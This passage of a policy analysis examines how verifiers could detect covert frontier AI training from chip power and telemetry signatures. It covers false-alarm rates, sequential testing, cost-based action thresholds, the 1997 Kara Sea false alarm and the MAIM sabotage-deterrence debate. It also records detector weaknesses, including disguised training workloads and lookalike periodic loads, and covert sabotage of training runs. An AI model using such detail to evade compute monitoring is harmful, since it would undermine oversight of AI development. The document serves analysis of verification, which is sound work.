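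The classifier correctly categorized 97 percent of recordings from models it had not encountered before. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

All the inference recordings in the test show a model reading prompts, which is only part of inference. A chatbot also has to generate its answers, one word or part of a word at a time, which loads the chip differently.

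Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips report themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, so they needed no extra sensor. They collected nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, over 1,404 runs on systems of up to eight chips, and divided the data into 30-second windows. Their classifier labelled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

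A simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for every byte it moves to or from memory, would have failed. On one type of chip, about 35 percent of the 286 tested configurations that involved no training had calculated ratios within the range typical of training. The classifier does better because it uses patterns over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls.

The study also reports a precision of 97 percent, but precision depends on how common training is, and 867 of the study's 1,404 runs were training. The true positive rate of 98.9 percent and false positive rate of 3.06 percent give a likelihood ratio of about 32. If only one window in 20 showed training, about 63 percent of the classifier's flags would be correct.

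Operators can make their training harder to detect by disguising it, though this usually takes extra computing. On the hardest disguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right only 43 to 87 percent of the time.

### Learning what is normal instead

Both chip studies trained their classifiers on labelled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector for one H200 that learned only the work the operator had declared (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training.

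The detector also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It generated text for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms during text generation, but so short a test is weak evidence of a low error rate. By the rule of thumb for tests with no errors, the false alarm rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day.

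Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the undeclared training runs. Both groups used the same type of chip, though Kimpson's model was much smaller and the measuring equipment differed. An inspector using either classifier at a new site would not have known which mistake to expect.

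Normal work is also hard to characterize. When the detector learned from a few minutes of text generation on one day, it flagged 29 percent of the text generation on other days. When its examples left out idling, it flagged 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Another calibration mistake made it miss all 188 training episodes on the test day, while raising no false alarms on text generation or idling. Because a detector that raises no alarms may be broken, an inspector would have to test it regularly on known training.

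An alarm from this kind of detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

### How false alarms add up

A day has 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, the site meter would raise about three false alarms a day at one ordinary facility, and about 2,900 a day across 1,000 of them. If the windows were independent, a verifier who flagged every facility with at least one alarm would flag about 94.5 percent of ordinary facilities within a day.

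However, a real training run sets off the alarm repeatedly. At 96 percent detection, a facility that trained all day would cause about 276 alarms, compared with three at an ordinary facility. The verifier can therefore make far fewer mistakes by judging the whole day's evidence together.

Kimpson and colleagues do this with a test that can raise a flag at any time. They simulated 5,000 windows from facilities without a large training run. For each new window, they work out *p*, the share of those ordinary windows that look at least as much like training. The window then contributes a factor:

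factor = 1 / (2 × √*p*)

| Share of ordinary windows that score as high (*p*) | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.02% (none of the 5,000) | 35 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows come in and flags the facility when the product passes 1,000. Two windows that each outscored all 5,000 ordinary ones would be enough, since 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250. The flag could then come after ten minutes. Five windows at the 1 percent level would also be enough.

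The factors for an ordinary facility average 1, so their product doesn't tend to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The calculation resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, but the verifier needs a good description only of ordinary facilities, not of training.

The researchers ran the test on one simulated day at each of 2,000 facilities with no large training run. It wrongly flagged three, or 0.15 percent, though the true rate could be from about 0.05 to 0.44 percent. A verifier watching 1,000 ordinary facilities would expect roughly one false flag a day instead of 2,900 alarms.

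The test can become slow to detect training if it runs for months without a restart. The product at an ordinary facility usually shrinks towards zero, so after a quiet month, even the strongest possible readings from a new training run would take about a day and a half to raise the product to 1,000. The verifier could restart the test every morning, but the one-in-1,000 risk would then apply to each day, and 1,000 ordinary facilities would produce about one false flag a day.

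### Other loads with a steady beat

Monitoring a facility's power use for longer reduces errors caused by chance. It doesn't help when an ordinary facility has a persistent power pattern that resembles training, because the same pattern produces false positives in window after window, and the accumulated evidence increasingly favors the wrong answer.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how badly this can go. They built three detection rules, each of which separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They set each rule to a 1 percent false-alarm rate and then tried five loads that involved no real training but had a regular cycle:

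- non-AI computing that repeats about as often as a training round
- a power controller that switches up and down
- inference with requests that arrive in regular bursts
- a program that calculates changes to the weights but never applies them
- a program that goes through every step of training and then discards the result

Each rule labelled each of these loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. The 1 percent rate applied only to the irregular inference that the researchers had used to calibrate the rules.

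Some inference that is normal in a large AI business may have such a cycle too. Batch inference, which runs a model over a large set of documents in one go, may repeat the same cycle of computing and transferring data. A group of servers that only reads prompts may do the same under constant demand.

Power controllers may be less of a problem at large sites than the test suggests. On a real A100, the chip's own power management made its power draw rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied, which is within the range the detector searches. But controllers on different chips don't act in step, so across 10,000 chips their combined swing should be about 100 times that of one chip. Synchronised training should produce a swing about 10,000 times that of one chip.

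Verifiers could also list the rhythms that each facility's equipment produces and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with the vibrations of their instruments. Making the list would require access to the equipment. Even with the list, a detector that relies on the meter alone couldn't distinguish training from a load that produces exactly the same power readings.

### A thousand monitored sites

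Suppose a verifier takes one five-minute power reading at each of 1,000 AI sites, and a large training run dominates power use at 50 of them. If the test detects 96 percent of training sites and falsely flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag 48 of the 50 training sites and about 10 of the other 950. A flagged site would then have about an 83 percent chance of being a training site.

If the true false-alarm rate were 3.5 percent, that figure would fall to 59 percent. If only five of the 1,000 sites were training, it would fall to about a third, even with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

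The table compares this reading with three ways of using a whole day's data. It assumes that a day is long enough to detect all 50 training sites. The last row assumes that 5 percent of the other sites run a load whose power use rises and falls at regular intervals, and that the test always misclassifies it as training. That percentage is a guess, since nobody has measured how common such loads are.

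| How the verifier flags a site | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute reading | 48 | about 10 | 83% |
| At least one alarm during the day | 50 | about 900 | 5% |
| A day of accumulated evidence | 50 | about 1 | 98% |
| The same, with lookalikes at 5% of other sites | 50 | about 48 | 51% |

In the last row, almost all of the wrong flags come from the lookalikes, so the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate hardly matters. A verifier would learn more by measuring how often batch inference causes alarms at real sites than by improving the detector's sensitivity.

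A flag here is correct if training dominates the site's power use. Many such sites could be outside frontier programs, training recommender systems or modest language models. If 10 of the 50 training sites belonged to frontier programs, only 17 percent of flags from a single reading would be for one of those 10.

### Why a rhythm does not show the size of a model

The speed of the rhythm depends on the model, how much data the chips process in each round, how they divide the work, and the network and hardware. An analyst therefore can't infer the number of parameters or the total FLOP from a rhythm of one beat a second. The detector also compares each frequency only with the others in the same recording, so a small cluster and a huge one can get the same score.

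Total energy use is an imprecise measure of a run's size, because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an A100. The precision of the numbers made the biggest difference, and the values that the chip was multiplying also mattered.

They then estimated how much undeclared computing a verifier with a perfect power meter might be unable to rule out, even if the operator really did the declared work. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the machine could do in that period in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. It is an upper bound, assuming every uncertain quantity takes its least helpful value at once, so the real gap may be smaller. The bound fell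 to 0.059 when the researchers gave the verifier further powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions.

At a large site, even 0.059 can amount to more computing than the European threshold. At full speed, 32,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 5.9 percent of that is about 1.5 × 10^25. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured an A100 and no real run reaches full speed.

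A training rhythm is more informative when the analyst already knows roughly how many chips the site has. If a site with 32,000 H100s showed a strong rhythm for three months, a run of around 10^26 operations would be a reasonable estimate, though the site might have trained several smaller models in turn. A site with only 800 H100s couldn't have completed a run of that size in three months.

### Who can take these readings?

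None of these studies measured the power draw of a whole data center. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one chip. So did Kimpson and colleagues, who plan to measure real training across many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. The largest systems in the group, the eight-chip cloud systems that Rahman and Tajdari used, are about one four-thousandth the size of the cluster above. Ko and Zhu could compare their model of training with real sites only in general terms, because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

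Every method also needs access that an outside analyst usually lacks. Someone has to install the site meter where the operator can't tamper with it. The current probe has to go on the power cable of an individual chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. A treaty might give inspectors this access, but satellite images can't substitute for it. A utility could in principle fit a fast meter on its own side of the connection, if its government agreed.

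Telemetry needs no new sensors, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust readings from an operator who owns the chips.

Cloud providers are in a better position because they control the machines they rent out and could check whether a customer who claims to run a chatbot is training a model. They would still need to combine evidence over time. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a chip that never trained anything would be wrongly labeled as training about 88 times a day. The errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly, because a customer whose ordinary work resembled training could trigger them constantly while most others triggered none.

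## How sure should an analyst be before anyone acts on a flag?

A cloud provider that wrongly suspects a customer of training a model may waste an hour checking the account. If it closes the account instead, the same mistake could ruin the customer's business. The provider needs to be much surer before it closes the account, even though its evidence is the same in both cases. How much surer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

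### Weighing a wrong flag against a miss

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged organisation runs a frontier program. If officials act and the organisation turns out to be ordinary, their mistake costs *W*. If they do nothing and the program is real, their mistake costs *M*. On average, the two choices cost:

acting: (1 − *p*) × *W*

doing nothing: *p* × *M*

Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

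*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The probability needed to justify acting depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If missing a program is 99 times as bad as a wasted desk review, a review is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. If missing a program is only as bad as wrongly acting, as it might be when the action is a sanction that could bankrupt an innocent company, the threshold is 50 percent.

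Under this rule, a list of flags with a precision of 1.8 percent can still be worth reviewing. Reviewing all 1,016 flags from the earlier example wastes 998 reviews, but the 18 correct flags each prevent a loss equal to 99 reviews, or 1,782 in all. If a miss were only 40 times as bad as a wasted review, the required precision would rise to 2.4 percent, and the office would lose more than it saved by reviewing the list.

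*M* includes only the harm that the action would prevent. A strongly worded letter might not stop a secret program, and then failing to send it would do almost no harm, however dangerous the program is.

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but an analyst can often wait. If a training run lasts 90 days, waiting a week for a better satellite image uses up little of the time available to respond. Waiting is riskier when the harm could occur within days.

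### Matching the response to the evidence

The table applies the rule to five responses. The cost ratios are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can recalculate the bar. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise an organisation from the starting odds of 1 to 499 to the bar.

| Response | What a mistake costs | Wrong flag : miss | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
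|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | A few hours of work | 1 : 99 | 1% | 5 |
| Written inquiry | Staff time on both sides | 1 : 19 | 5% | 26 |
| Inspection | Disruption, exposed trade secrets | 1 : 4 | 20% | 125 |
| Sanction | Lost business, perhaps bankruptcy | 1 : 1 | 50% | 499 |
| Sabotage | Destroyed property, possible retaliation | 19 : 1 | 95% | 9,481 |

Having enough chips for a 10^26 run had an estimated likelihood ratio of 166, which gave a 25 percent probability of a frontier AI program. On these figures, the flag would justify an inspection but not a sanction.

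No outside sign comes close to the ratio needed for sabotage, and nobody could prove that a test reached it. A test that catches 90 percent of real programs would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095 percent. To show that with the rule of thumb for error-free trials, an analyst would have to test about 31,600 ordinary organisations without a wrong flag, which is three times as many as the pool contains. That certainty has to come from direct evidence of what the chips are doing, such as a developer's own records.

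If the suspicion is correct, an inquiry also warns the people running the program that someone is looking. That is a reason to first finish any checks that won't alert them, even when the probability already justifies a letter.

### Why the cheap tests come first

Suppose that checking an organisation's hiring and funding records costs one unit, catches 90 percent of real programs, and wrongly flags 10 percent of organisations without one. A detailed study of an organisation's sites and suppliers costs 100 units and also catches 90 percent of real programs, but wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others.

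| Approach | Cost in units | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed study of all 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Cheap check of all, then detailed study of those flagged | 111,600 | 16 | 10 | 62% |

*Results if the errors of the two tests are independent.*

Running the detailed study before the cheap check would produce the same final list but cost nine times as much as the reverse order. The order also affects how many ordinary companies undergo the intrusive test.

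Two of the 20 real programs never reach the detailed study, which is a reason to make the first stage more lenient. A looser check that kept all 20 programs but flagged 30 percent of ordinary organisations would find about two more programs in the end, and the extra studies would cost nearly 200,000 units. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on the cost of a miss.

The 62 percent precision also depends on the detailed study measuring something different from the first test. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the lookalikes that reached it, instead of 1 percent, the final list would contain about 100 wrong flags and its precision would fall to 14 percent.

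### A suspected nuclear test in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. Two days after the tremor, an interagency committee chaired by the CIA told senior US officials that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test.

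Smith (1997) reconstructed the episode in the Washington Post article *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and on 27 August the U.S. government released a statement about a seismic event with "explosive characteristics". Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

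The committee had some grounds for suspicion. Satellite photographs showed technicians lowering test equipment into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings. The tremor came close to 5 a.m. at the site, which fitted the punctual timing of past tests, and some of the signals resembled those of earlier explosions. But an Air Force plane had sampled the air downwind on 14 August, after similar activity, and found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

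The location was the best evidence against a test. Within about an hour of the tremor, computers at an international monitoring center in Arlington, Virginia, had placed it more than 60 miles out to sea. The CIA's committee threw out the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations because it thought their sensors were badly calibrated. It concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Someone then garbled the alert, so it placed the event definitely at the site and listed the coordinates of an old Russian test. Intelligence officials couldn't explain the error.

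The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) set out the physical evidence in *Nature*. Seismic events send out fast compressional waves and slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a known explosion at the test site, so the tremor couldn't have come from the site. The compressional waves were also weak relative to the shear waves, as they are in earthquakes. An aftershock followed about four hours later, which is common after earthquakes. The sea where the tremor occurred was about 400 metres deep, and no one reported any sign of the huge drilling operation that a test there would have needed.

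Experts still differed slightly about what the event was. Richards and Kim held that it must have been an earthquake, and the Federation of American Scientists reported a strong consensus for that view among specialists in the US, Britain, Norway and Canada. On 4 November, after an expert panel had reviewed the case, the CIA (1997) said that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but that seismic data couldn't settle whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) points out that the government had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test.

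The panel did agree with the CIA that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site that month. Russia said they involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had run similar experiments in Nevada that summer. The equipment and cables were real signs of weapons work, but they could have come from either permitted experiments or a forbidden test. The analysts had also treated two unrelated events as connected.

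By the rule above, asking Moscow for an explanation within days of the alert was reasonable, because a mistaken question does little harm. A formal complaint and a public statement needed stronger evidence, and a few more days would have changed the evidence available. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August, six days before the statement came out, that they were quite confident the event was offshore. The CIA said in its defence that its analysts had met the short deadlines policymakers expect for a possible nuclear test. Richards and Kim accept that officials may have to decide before the best data arrive, but in this case the location data had come early.

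Alarms like this one would recur even with careful analysts. Smith reports that the treaty's monitoring network would have to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If a method misclassified one natural event in 1,000, it would produce about 20 false alarms a year, and most years would probably include no real test. Most natural events are easier to dismiss than this one, which happened within about 100 kilometres of a test site where people were active at the time.

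### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a very large response to a suspected Chinese AI effort. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

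One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence and found nothing to support Helberg's claim, as he describes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

The report does describe China's ambition to lead the world in AI, which Beijing stated in a 2017 plan. Lovely argued that this plan reads like ordinary industrial policy, and that its 2030 target for the size of the AI industry is only a little above a commercial market forecast. He also found technical mistakes in the report, such as a reference to OpenAI as a model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles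 than the United States. New intelligence later showed that it had four. Lovely claimed only that the commission hadn't shown that China was pursuing AGI, and he didn't rule it out.

The commission received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex. The public report does not name AI among the briefing topics, so an outsider can't tell whether secret evidence supported the recommendation.

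Commissioner Michael Kuiken defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for the intelligence community to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He also argued that everyone was heading toward AGI and said he would rather the American government had it first. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

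The interview took place shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American officials with a strong model. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that a Chinese company could build advanced models cheaply. But DeepSeek was a private developer backed by a hedge fund, not the kind of government crash program that Helberg's remark and the Manhattan Project comparison suggested.

Kuiken is in effect arguing for a low action threshold, because he thinks missing a Chinese program would do so much harm that the United States should act on weak evidence. The rule allows that, but under it he must also weigh the harm of a false positive, which here goes beyond wasted money. If China had no such program, an American one might persuade it to start. In a comment that Obsolete republished, the writer Gwern relays an account by Steve Hsu, who had met Chinese officials, investors and researchers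 and concluded that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. The account is second-hand and dates from 2024. Gwern expects that an American breakthrough would prompt Beijing to declare an emergency and begin racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticise the commission's plan for a different reason. They argue that satellites would easily spot a giant American project and that China wouldn't just wait for it to succeed.

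*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control could dominate every rival, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. The paper also argues that rivals could stop such a project fairly easily. A state that understands this should expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, and should hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

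The responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The authors want rivals to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They also want inspections, so that states don't attack data centers that only run consumer services.

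Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe each other well enough, and that their errors run in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to attack, when China was only building a national cloud service. It might also overlook a new model design that gave China the lead. Arnold gives four reasons for expecting such errors:

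- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms and data methods matter too. DeepSeek's advance surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and confirm it.
- Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch at once.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, since an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may spread false information in response.

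The first reason matters most for false positives, because outsiders have trouble telling what a stockpile of chips is for. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. That seems right for very large sites, but the evidence for sites below 10 megawatts is poor, and finding a building doesn't show who uses it.

The uncertainty can also make an attack more tempting. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to strike and decides to strike first. Under the threshold rule, a state that considers a miss 1,000 times worse than a mistaken attack would act on any probability above 0.1 percent. The base rate in the pool of 10,000 was 0.2 percent, so the state would consider every organisation in the pool worth attacking before it had looked at any evidence. The mistake is to treat a miss as a catastrophe and a wrongful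 attack as minor, when a wrongful attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the test on paper filters, but some senior officials still doubted that it had happened. The essay predicts that superintelligence would leave no equivalent sample.

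### Red lines, and what sabotage can achieve

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The institute is a nonprofit that favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI. Three of the conditions concern the red line. Others must be able to state it clearly and monitor it, and a rival must not be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it.

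Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors, as the threshold for a response. MIRI answers that this threshold is dangerously late and that developers can approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. A company that uses AI to write ordinary software would look much the same from outside as one automating AI research.

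MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a program, there is less to lose by missing one, so the threshold rule requires more certainty before anyone acts.

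Suppose a rival's success would cost 100 units and sabotaging the wrong target would cost 50. If sabotage always worked, an analyst would need to be at least 33 percent sure that the target was real to justify it. If it worked one time in four, sabotaging a real target would save 25 units on average, and the threshold would be 67 percent. If retaliation for hitting a real target also cost 20 units, the net saving would be 5 and the threshold 91 percent. If retaliation cost 25 units or more, there would be no saving, and no amount of evidence would justify sabotage.

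MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the gathering of chips in large data centers, which others can see more easily. This would also change what counts as a false positive. If the rule banned large clusters for any purpose, a cloud provider that built one would be breaking it, whatever the chips were used for. There would be fewer mistaken accusations, but ordinary businesses would lose large clusters that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

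In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates how likely the standoff is to arise if the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

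These probabilities are one researcher's judgments. If each were ten points higher, the product would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 percent. Delaney lists fear of escalation and the lack of clear red lines among the reasons China might hold back. He also notes that ambiguous threats can work, since Russia is wary of sending aircraft into NATO airspace because it doesn't know exactly what would get them shot down.

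Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The reply appeared in the same magazine as Arnold's essay; Hendrycks edits the magazine, and his center funds it. They agree that poor observation raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that risk and say the race would frighten states even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed escalation ladders, inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely than they are now.

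They also think rivals would have time to react, because most projections have the step from automated research to superintelligence taking months or years. On red lines, they point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. A state can also use small, early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that pressed on anyway would have to spend heavily on protection.

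Their first point is sound, since spies would misread chip purchases with or without a theory of deterrence. But a policy of sabotage changes what happens after a misreading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state responds to an attack, although false warnings were also a danger. Under MAIM, a state acts on its own judgment that a project is an imminent threat, so the accuracy of that judgment matters much more.

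Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence works even if the victim can't identify the saboteur. But a wrongly flagged developer may then see only that its training runs keep failing. It wouldn't know that anyone suspected it, and the saboteur might never learn of the mistake.

### How a wrongly flagged party can clear itself

A flagged organisation can clear itself only with evidence that a real program would struggle to produce. A denial is almost no evidence either way. Iraq's statement about its aluminium tubes is an example.

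Suppose a company's chip count has raised the probability that it runs a frontier program to 25 percent, and inspectors visit and find nothing. If inspectors clear 95 percent of companies without a program and wrongly clear 10 percent of companies with one, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. The probability falls to 3.4 percent, which is below the illustrative bar for a written inquiry but above the bar for a desk review. The analyst should stop contacting the company and keep its file open.

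Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence than it looks. If 90 percent of real programs and half of ordinary companies would refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a real program only from 25 to 38 percent. Governments also refuse for ordinary reasons. Before its Nevada experiments, the US administration rejected arms control groups' suggestion to admit international observers, and a senior Pentagon official called the idea unnecessary and imprudent.

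Declarations help when someone can check them. A developer could state how many chips it has at each site and what the chips are used for, and a verifier could compare the statement with purchase records, images and perhaps readings from a tamper-resistant power meter. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. They also propose an AI system that would inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is creating a forbidden kind of model. This would protect trade secrets, but they call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the system.

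The test-ban treaty has a procedure of this kind, with consultations and on-site inspections. A White House official told the Post that the Kara Sea dispute showed why the treaty was needed. But inspectors would have found little to examine after an undersea earthquake, so the seismic records did more to clear Russia than a visit could have.

No such treaty covers AI, and MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about how one could begin. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when its threat applied. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states won't hurry to open their data centers without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. Threats may well persuade a suspicious rival to negotiate, but they also give developers a reason to hide, which would make innocent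 ones harder to clear.

Delaney points out that people who favour MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI laboratories, because rivals who can see what is going on inside would have less reason to attack. That weaker security would also let rivals steal the models.

Clearing a suspect also depends on whether the accuser will publish evidence that the accusation was wrong. In September 1997 the director of the Arlington monitoring center was due to present the center's analysis at a scientific meeting, including its finding that the Kara Sea event was most likely an earthquake. The Pentagon had approved the talk but withdrew permission at the last minute. The official responsible told Smith that nobody had vetted the paper. Richards and Kim suspected that bureaucratic concerns were the reason, and noted that many researchers still couldn't get the data.
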